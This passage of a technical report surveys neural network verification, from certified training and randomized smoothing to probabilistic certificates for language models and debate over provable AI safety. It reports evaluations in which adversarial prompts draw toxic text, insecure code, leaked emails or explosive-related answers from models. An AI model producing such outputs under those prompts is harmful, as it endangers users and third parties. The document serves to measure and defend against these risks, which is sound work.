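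In Kaulen's runs, 2,994 of the 60,000 proofs timed out. Some of those images may still be robust, so for the wide CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, the true share of correct and robust answers could be anywhere from 60.28 to 74.61 percent. For the narrower one, the range is 66.04 to 72.62 percent. The wide network may therefore be the more robust of the two and still have the lower score. At 8/255 a perfect verifier would add at most 1.34 points, so there the networks themselves are the problem. (Kaulen drew 18 of the 60 instances in the competition benchmark from these timeouts, which helps explain why α,β-CROWN solved only 38.)

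Progress at 8/255 has nearly stopped. In Melis and colleagues' comparison, plain interval training certifies 35.28 percent and their own 2026 method 35.84 percent. SortNet, whose architecture limits how quickly its outputs can change, reaches 40.39 percent. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, gave older and newer methods the same automated tuning and also found only small differences at 8/255. The gains at 2/255 are larger.

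Kaulen and colleagues also found that published figures are too optimistic, because researchers commonly choose training settings based on test set results. When they chose settings using separate images instead, the trade-offs between standard and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 were always worse. The same caution probably applies to the table above, since Kaulen trained those networks with the same software library.

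Longer time limits may not be worth the extra computation either. For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, cutting the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds reduced total verification time from 1,311 hours to 208 without changing which settings performed best. Kaulen and colleagues would rather researchers trained networks that can be verified quickly.

### From PixelDP to randomized smoothing

Another approach uses random noise to certify predictions instead of analyzing the network. It began with PixelDP, a defense that Mathias Lécuyer, Roxana Geambasu and colleagues developed at Columbia University. In an announcement about Google-funded follow-up work, Columbia gives the example of a building that uses face recognition to open its doors. If the system can't certify its prediction for someone, that person has to use a key.

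PixelDP borrows from differential privacy, a way of adding noise to a calculation so that changing one record in a database barely alters the distribution of results. In PixelDP, the image plays the part of the database and the pixels are the records. Suppose a classifier sees an image x with random noise added and returns label A with probability p_A and the runner-up B with probability p_B. Differential privacy limits how far these probabilities can move when someone replaces x with a nearby image x′:

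p_A(x′) ≥ e^(−η)(p_A − δ) and p_B(x′) ≤ e^η·p_B + δ.

Here η and δ measure how much the noise hides. A remains the most likely label as long as the lower limit for A exceeds the upper limit for B. For noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a standard formula connects η and δ to the ℓ2 distance r between the images:

r = ση / √(2 ln(1.25/δ)), for η up to 1.

With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the best choice of η and δ certifies a distance of about 0.2.

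That guarantee is valid, but it covers a smaller distance than it could. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter derived the largest distance that these probabilities can justify. Their smoothed classifier g returns the label that the original network f gives most often on noisy copies of x.

The proof looks for the worst possible f. Suppose an attacker moves the image a distance r in some direction. Of all classifiers that return A with probability p_A at x, the one that loses the most votes has a flat boundary at right angles to that direction. It returns A for noise that falls short of the boundary and something else beyond it. Along any single direction the noise is an ordinary bell curve, so after the move

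p_A(x′) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. By the same argument,

p_B(x′) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ).

A wins as long as its lower limit is higher than B's upper limit. Solving for r gives the certified radius:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

For the same example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. This is more than three times the PixelDP distance. At a distance of 0.5, A would still have at least 61 percent of the vote, and at 0.64 the worst case is a tie.

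Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius without knowing more about f. The formula assumes nothing about how f works, so f can be as large as the computer can handle. But f must be able to recognize noisy images, so they trained theirs on images with the same kind of noise. The paper's acknowledgements list a grant from the Bosch Center for AI and no NSF award.

### What the samples cost

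Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a real network, so the program estimates it by counting votes. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to find a value that p_A almost certainly exceeds. They then used that value for p_A and set p_B to 1 − p_A, which simplifies the radius to σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

Even a unanimous vote for A doesn't prove that the true probability of A, p, is 1. The chance of n votes in a row for A is pⁿ. At 99.9 percent confidence, the program can rule out only values of p for which pⁿ is below 0.001, so the best lower limit on p is 0.001^(1/n). For n = 100,000, this limit is 0.99993, and Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.8. The certified radius therefore can't exceed about 3.8σ, even for a network that returns A for every image. Reaching 4σ would take about 218,000 unanimous votes, and 5σ about 24 million.

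Increasing σ raises this limit but obscures the image with more noise. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier had a standard accuracy of 67 percent with σ = 0.25 and 44 percent with σ = 1.

Certifying one ImageNet photograph took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on a graphics card. At that rate, the full set of 50,000 test images would take more than 1,500 hours, according to *RRISE* (2026). Making a prediction without a radius took only 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies, but the classifier abstained 12 percent of the time because the vote was too close. By moving an image almost to the edge of its certified radius, attackers may be able to force the classifier to abstain without ever making it wrong.

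*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification nearly ten times as fast, using a linear approximation of the network near each image to calculate the effect of noise. How far such a certificate can be trusted depends on how well the approximation's error is controlled.

Smoothing also leaves a small chance of a false certificate, which no number of samples can eliminate. At 99.9 percent confidence, 50,000 certificates could include up to 50 false ones on average. *LipNeXt* (2026), which proposes a method without randomness, treats even this rate as too high for security-critical uses and warns that reducing it takes many more samples. But with unanimous votes, cutting the risk from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of samples needed for the same radius.

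The more serious weakness is that an ℓ2 certificate covers only very small ℓ∞ changes to a large image. If an attacker shifts each of an image's d numbers by ε, the ℓ2 distance is ε√d. A typical ImageNet input has 150,528 numbers, so √d is about 388. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 therefore covers a shift of only 0.0013 in every number at once, a third of the smallest brightness step in the file. Covering a shift of 8/255 would take an ℓ2 radius of about 12. With 100,000 samples, that requires σ to be at least 3.2, more than three times the whole range from black to white.

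A better calculation from the same votes can't certify a larger region, because Cohen and colleagues proved that the region normal noise protects is exactly an ℓ2 ball. They also noted that larger images tolerate more noise, since it averages out across neighboring pixels. Making an image four times as wide and high multiplies √d by four, but may also allow up to four times the noise. The ℓ∞ radius therefore need not shrink as resolution increases, but it is small to begin with.

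### ImageNet results since 2019

Much of the progress since 2019 has come from removing the noise before classification. In denoised smoothing, an image-generating diffusion model removes most of the noise from each copy, and an ordinary classifier then labels the result. The denoised image never exactly matches the original, and the difference can cause the classifier to mislabel it. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) trained the classifier on deliberately badly denoised images to make it less sensitive to these differences. They report a new state of the art.

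| ℓ2 radius on ImageNet | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 64% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 40% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 29% |

The 2025 figures come from only 100 test images, so the 74 percent has a margin of error of about 9 points. The improvement since 2019 is too large to be due to chance, but chance could explain the lead over the previous best method, which scored 68 percent in the same paper. Each noisy copy also takes more computation to classify than before, because it has to pass through a diffusion model with 552 million parameters and then a classifier with 87 million.

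Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, dropped the assumption that every image needs the same amount of noise. Low noise is best for certifying small radii and high noise for large ones, so they added a second smoothed network that picks the noise level σ for each image. The guarantee holds if σ is constant throughout the certified region. Because the second network is also smoothed, it has its own certified radius, within which its choice of σ can't change. The final radius is the smaller of the two, and the two risks of error add up. Sun and colleagues report relative gains on ImageNet of 8.6 percent at radius 0.5 and 17.1 percent at radius 1.0, with about 60 percent more computation, but these relative figures don't show whether the method would beat 74 percent.

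### Rotations, brightness and computer systems

Small pixel changes are mathematically convenient to study, but they don't cover what happens when a camera tilts or the lighting changes. Rotating a photograph by two degrees can turn a white pixel at the edge of an object black, which is the largest ℓ∞ change possible. A verifier can handle rotation by treating the angle as the input and bounding each pixel over a range of angles. Existing tools were too slow to do this at every training step.

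Gagandeep Singh's group at Illinois wrote a verifier that runs on graphics processors and certifies images 60 to 42,600 times as fast as earlier verifiers. In *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, they used it to train networks with deterministic guarantees of robustness to changes such as rotation and scaling. They also verified this kind of robustness in a network for autonomous driving, which they describe as a first.

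Bo Li's group, also at Illinois, applied smoothing to the same sort of problem. The method can add noise to the transformation instead of to every pixel, for example by brightening or darkening the whole image at random. The noise then has one dimension instead of 150,528. *Certifiably Trustworthy Deep Learning Systems at Scale* (Li, 2023), a doctoral thesis from the group, reports 70.0 percent certified accuracy on ImageNet against any brightness change within 40 percent. If that means 40 percent of the full scale, the ℓ2 distance can reach about 155, about 300 times the radius of 0.5 in the table above. The guarantee can extend this far because it covers only brightness changes, and not an attacker who changes single pixels. The thesis's acknowledgements name no funder, so this result does not count here as NSF-funded.

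Certified training also works for specifications unrelated to images. Cheng Tan's group at Northeastern builds networks for databases and other computer systems. Ladner and colleagues describe typical requirements from a benchmark Tan helped create. A network that predicts where a record is stored must never be off by more than a set amount, and some networks must give a larger output whenever the input is larger.

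Tan's group builds networks that meet a specification by alternating between training and verification. *Building Verified Neural Networks for Computer Systems with Ouroboros* reports verified networks for all five applications the group studied. Using the specification during training made this loop 2.8 times as fast on average as a basic version.

NSF's public repository lists award 2148583 for the geometric paper and award 2237295 for Ouroboros. Neither award has been confirmed as coming from the Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace program, so this report describes both papers only as NSF-funded.

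## Whether verification can scale to large models

A verification problem can be large because the network has many parameters, because many inputs can vary at once, or because the specification covers a broad range of behavior. A method may handle one kind of size well and fail on another. The network sizes that Ladner and colleagues list for the 2026 competition show that parameter count alone is misleading.

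| Network | Task | Parameters | Varying inputs | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Classify photographs | 138 million | Up to 150,528 | The label stays the same |
| Two-level lattice networks | None (randomly generated) | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | The output stays above or below a random number |
| Image generators | Draw a vehicle at a requested distance | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | A second network reads roughly that distance off the image |
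| Vision transformers | Classify small photographs | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | The label stays the same |
| ACAS Xu | Advise aircraft on avoiding collisions | 13,000 | 5 | The advice follows rules written by engineers |
| Sentence classifiers | Sort sentences into two classes | About 4,000 | 30 | The class stays the same |

The largest lattice network has nearly half as many parameters as VGG-16, but many of its weights are zero and it has only two inputs. A verifier can divide the square of possible inputs into small pieces and bound the network's output on each. With 3,072 inputs, halving each input's range once would give 2³⁰⁷² pieces.

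The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG-16 but are still hard to verify. Every pixel of the input image can vary at once, and attention, the central operation in a transformer, multiplies computed values together, so bounds for ReLUs are not enough. The benchmark's designers made the networks easier to verify by cutting them to two or three layers and replacing one standard component. The resulting networks label only about 60 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and α,β-CROWN still left many of the specifications unproved.

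The sentence classifiers use a separate language model, Sentence-BERT, to turn each sentence into numbers. The proof covers only the tiny network that takes those numbers as input, so it does not verify the language model.

Relusplitter, another benchmark, rewrites a network so that it computes exactly the same outputs but is harder to verify. It replaces ReLUs that are always on or always off over the input set with ReLUs that can be either. Difficulty depends on how many such units a verifier has to handle, and that number varies with the input set as well as the network.

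### Worst-case complexity

Skeptics have a theorem on their side. Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete, which means that a fast method for every case would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. One of these is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses with three terms each. The competition's logic puzzles are 3-SAT problems, and translating one into a network is simple. Write 1 for true and 0 for false, and take the clause "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃". The unit

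ReLU(x₃ − x₁ − x₂)

outputs 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. Adding up one such unit per clause counts the failures. An input could cheat by taking a value such as 0.5, but

x − ReLU(2x − 1)

is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between, so a second total exposes any cheating. An input that makes both totals zero solves the puzzle. A verifier that could always find such an input quickly, or prove that none exists, would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

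This is a statement about the worst case. Networks used in practice aren't built to encode logic puzzles, and researchers can train networks to be easy to verify. But ordinary networks can also be hard to verify. As the previous section described, α,β-CROWN failed on all ten images it tried with an ordinary adversarially trained classifier.

Until recently, theorists could make the stronger claim that verification takes exponential time in the worst case, if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. The hypothesis was that 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables, and the network above grows only in proportion to the puzzle. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow described that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic published its own refutation the same month in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. This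 argument for an exponential lower bound therefore no longer holds.

The link between verification and 3-SAT doesn't provide a fast verifier. Whether P equals NP remains open, and an algorithm can run in less than exponential time and still be too slow to use. For example, 2^(n/log₂ n) steps is about 2⁷⁵⁰ for a network of n = 10,000 units. Translating a trained network into 3-SAT also takes many more variables than the network has units, because the formula must encode all the arithmetic on the weights. A faster 3-SAT algorithm may therefore not speed up verification.

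### Loose bounds in deep networks

Depth is a more practical obstacle. If each layer doubled the slack in a verifier's bounds, thirty layers would multiply it by about a billion.

In 2019, Hadi Salman and colleagues found that better approximations of single units would not help much. They studied methods that enclose each ReLU separately in a convex shape, such as the region between two straight lines, and used more than 22 years of processor time to compute the best bounds any such method could reach. These were not much better than the faster bounds already in use, and a wide gap remained between what the bounds could prove and what attacks could break. Salman and colleagues called this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

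The two-ReLU network from earlier, f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) + 0.25, has the same problem. The best linear bounds give a lower bound of −0.25, although the true minimum is 0.25. Splitting into cases gets past the barrier, but the number of cases can become enormous.

Cutting planes offer another way past it. These are extra inequalities that connect several units. Let a be the output of the first ReLU and b the output of the second. With separate enclosures, a = 0 and b = 0.25 are both allowed at x = 0, which is where the −0.25 comes from. The real network never produces that combination, because b is at most a/2 for every x from −1 to 1. Adding this inequality gives

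f = a − 2b + 0.25 ≥ a − a + 0.25 = 0.25,

which is the exact minimum, without any splitting. α,β-CROWN uses cutting planes as well as case splitting. In a large network, the difficulty is finding useful inequalities among thousands of units.

Researchers can also use networks that are easier to verify. The structure of lattice networks allows fast special-purpose algorithms, and certified training keeps bounds tight but reduces accuracy somewhat. None of the language model certificates described below rely on certified training.

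### Specifying the right property

Even a verifier that could handle any network would need a formal statement of what to prove, and nobody can write "harmless" as a formula over text. The inputs are also hard to define. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that a specification should cover the inputs a network will actually meet, but that these usually have no precise mathematical definition. Researchers therefore settle for small regions around known examples.

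Those regions can be wrong too. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues examined counterexamples that α,β-CROWN found for classifiers of handwritten digits and small photographs. In one case, a handwritten 0 had changed until it also resembled a 6, so the network's answer of "6" was reasonable even though it violated local robustness. For one digit network, they used other classifiers to identify 48 of 695 counterexamples where the answer was similarly defensible. Checking by hand raised the number to 79, or about 11 percent. Robustness is probably the easiest property in the field to specify, so harder ones may have the same problem.

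One response to the scaling problem is to prove narrower properties. The engineers behind ACAS Xu wrote rules about five input measurements. One rule is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. This approach works because each input has a physical meaning, whereas a single pixel or word means much less by itself.

Another approach is to verify a small component of a larger system. The sentence classifiers' designers suggest that verified networks could screen messages before they reach a larger model. Their classifiers recognize requests for medical advice and questions about whether a chatbot is human. For each sentence, the designers generated variations with the same meaning, turned them into numbers with Sentence-BERT, and drew the smallest box that contained the results. A proof covers every point in the box, but a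 new paraphrase may fall outside it, and many points inside may not match any sentence. Cordeiro and colleagues call this mismatch between real objects and their numerical versions the embedding gap.

Researchers can also give up on "always" and ask how often a model misbehaves. That is how most certificates for language models work.

### Certificates for language models

The NSF-funded position paper *The Case for Scalable Quantitative Neural Network Analysis* explains that formal methods give guarantees but are hard to scale to networks of realistic size, while sampling scales to them but gives no sound guarantee. Gagandeep Singh's group at Illinois has worked on both approaches.

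The group's BEAVER tool (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) proves bounds on the probability that a language model gives an acceptable response. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token, so its possible responses form a tree. BEAVER searches this tree from the most probable branches down, and a separate program, the oracle, checks whether each finished response is acceptable. If the acceptable responses found so far have a total probability of 0.5, the unacceptable ones 0.2, and the unexplored branches 0.3, the chance of an acceptable response must be between 0.5 and 0.8. The interval is valid whenever the search stops, and Wadhwa and colleagues proved that no other search order reaches a given precision with fewer runs of the model.

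The tests covered five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, using 300 prompts per task. Many of the prompts wrapped a request in instructions meant to provoke bad behavior. A prompt counts as "risky" if the chance of an unacceptable response is proved to be above 10 percent, and as "safe" if it is proved to be at most 10 percent, so a "safe" prompt may still produce an unacceptable response as often as one time in ten.

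| Model | Toxic text: risky / safe / undecided | Insecure code: risky / safe / undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54 / 142 / 104 | 103 / 54 / 143 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 281 / 1 / 18 | 117 / 59 / 124 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 262 / 0 / 38 | 120 / 19 / 161 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 93 / 74 / 133 | 97 / 57 / 146 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 279 / 1 / 20 | 155 / 25 / 120 |

Llama-3.3-70B has about a million times as many parameters as the competition's vision transformers, yet a proof takes only about two minutes per prompt. Each proof covers a single prompt, so BEAVER runs the model instead of bounding its values over a region, and more parameters only make each run slower. Changing one word of the prompt requires a new proof. The responses were also short, at most 32 tokens for the toxic text and code tasks and 16 for a third task on leaking email addresses, and the number of branches grows quickly with length.

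The proofs also depend on the oracle, which for toxicity is Detoxify, an unverified neural network. The certificate therefore covers only how likely the model is to write something that Detoxify scores as toxic. Even so, BEAVER can reveal risks that reading a model's output would miss. Wadhwa and colleagues tested two reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. When the code drafted in the reasoning passed the security check, the final answer was still provably risky 22 percent of the time for one model and 49 percent for the other.

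Because the 300 prompts were a random sample from a larger collection, Wadhwa and colleagues could conclude with 95 percent confidence that at least 42 percent of the collection's email prompts are risky for every model tested. The verdict on each sampled prompt is proved, but the conclusion about the whole collection is a statistical inference.

Lumos, also from Singh's group, is a programming language for describing such collections. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) used it to certify that Qwen-VL, a model that reads images, gives a safe answer at most 10 percent of the time in scenarios where a car turns right in the rain. They also found, with 95 percent confidence, that the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 has at least a 24 percent chance of revealing private email information under adversarial prompts. This report treats Lumos as NSF-funded, though the programs that made its awards are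 unconfirmed. No NSF award is confirmed for BEAVER.

Chaudhary and colleagues call the older approach of analyzing a network's weights "fundamentally incompatible" with modern language model systems, because it doesn't scale, its bounds are too loose, and companies keep the weights of their best models private. The researchers build such verifiers themselves, so this is a significant concession. They argue that statistical certificates are the strongest guarantees available for real deployments.

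Those guarantees are weakest for rare failures. If none of n randomly drawn prompts causes a failure, the upper limit of the standard 95 percent interval for the failure rate is 1 − 0.025^(1/n). For 300 prompts, that is 1.2 percent. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about 3.7 million prompts without a failure. An attacker also doesn't draw prompts at random, so a low average failure rate offers little protection if the few prompts that fail are easy to find.

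Other groups have studied rare failures directly. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, from a European project, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search the tree of responses for harmful branches and add up their probabilities. The total is a proven lower limit on the chance of harm, so the method can prove that a model is unsafe but not that it is safe. They guide the search with a direction in the model's internal values that tends to accompany harmful text. Poor guidance makes the search find less, but the limit remains valid. For a prompt asking a 3-billion-parameter Llama model how to make an explosive, they proved a chance of at least 4 in 10 million that the answer names one of three listed chemicals. Random sampling with the same budget found no such answer and could only put the chance below about 5 percent.

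*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) makes the tree smaller by keeping only the most probable tokens at each step. The method can then verify formal properties of text generation for models such as Llama, Gemma and Mistral. The proof applies to this restricted version of the model. BEAVER also discards improbable tokens, but it counts their probability as undecided, so its bounds hold for the full model.

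### Proofs about the world

A wider dispute is whether proofs could protect people from dangerous AI. Proofs about a network's outputs are easy to confuse with proofs about what happens in the world. Most NSF-funded work proves local properties of a network, such as local robustness. Such a proof can show that a network keeps reading a stop sign correctly, but it can't show that the car will stop.

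*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) calls for proofs about what a system does in its environment. The approach needs a world model that describes how the environment responds to the system, a safety specification that describes acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification within the model. The world model needs only enough detail for the specification, and where knowledge is incomplete, it can cautiously allow for more outcomes than could really happen. The guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of proof that harm is impossible.

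One benchmark in the 2026 competition is a small version of this problem. It requires a proof that a neural network keeps a simulated drone stable. The world model is another small network, trained to imitate the drone's physics in two dimensions, so a proof applies to the real drone only to the extent that the imitation is accurate. The whole benchmark has six inputs and 275 parameters.

Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* focuses on this gap between model and reality. He gives the example of the Perseverance rover, whose engineers used formal verification to rule out certain software faults before it landed on Mars. The proof didn't cover the landing itself, or even a defective transistor in the computer. Dickson argues that adequate models of the threats that worry people most are not close to being developed. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless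 would require predicting its effects on a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, similarly said that such proofs would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

One commenter on Dickson's essay objected that it addresses a harder problem than the one posed by the advocates it criticizes. They had suggested, for instance, a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens, which requires comparing sequences with a list, not simulating a body. The objection is fair, but the narrower proof also protects against less, since it doesn't cover dangerous sequences missing from the list. Much of the dispute is about whether there are enough properties that are simple enough to model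 and still prevent serious harm.

Steve Omohundro, whose proposals Dickson criticizes, replied that he agreed with most of the essay's specific points but not its conclusions. He expected AI systems to become much better at mathematics within a decade, and adversaries to become much more powerful. The first prediction has held up well. An AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis and supplied a machine-checked proof, and another wrote the competition's second-best verifier. But better provers don't supply missing facts about biology, so this progress helps most with verifying software.

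*Provably Safe AI*, another FAR.AI talk, describes a way to exploit that. Researchers trained a small network to add numbers, used an automated method to extract its algorithm as Python code, and proved in the language Dafny that the code adds any numbers correctly. The proof covers only the code, so users would have to run the code instead of the network. This approach avoids having to bound a huge network, but it works only if someone can turn what the network has learned into a readable program, which is much harder for conversation than for addition.

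The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* also favors using AI to write verified software, but doesn't consider it a substitute for other safety work. Developers who gave up general-purpose AI for verified tools would lose out to competitors who didn't. *Provably Safe AI* proposes to change those incentives through a legal ban on artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety bounds, much as countries ban the sale of drugs that lack them.
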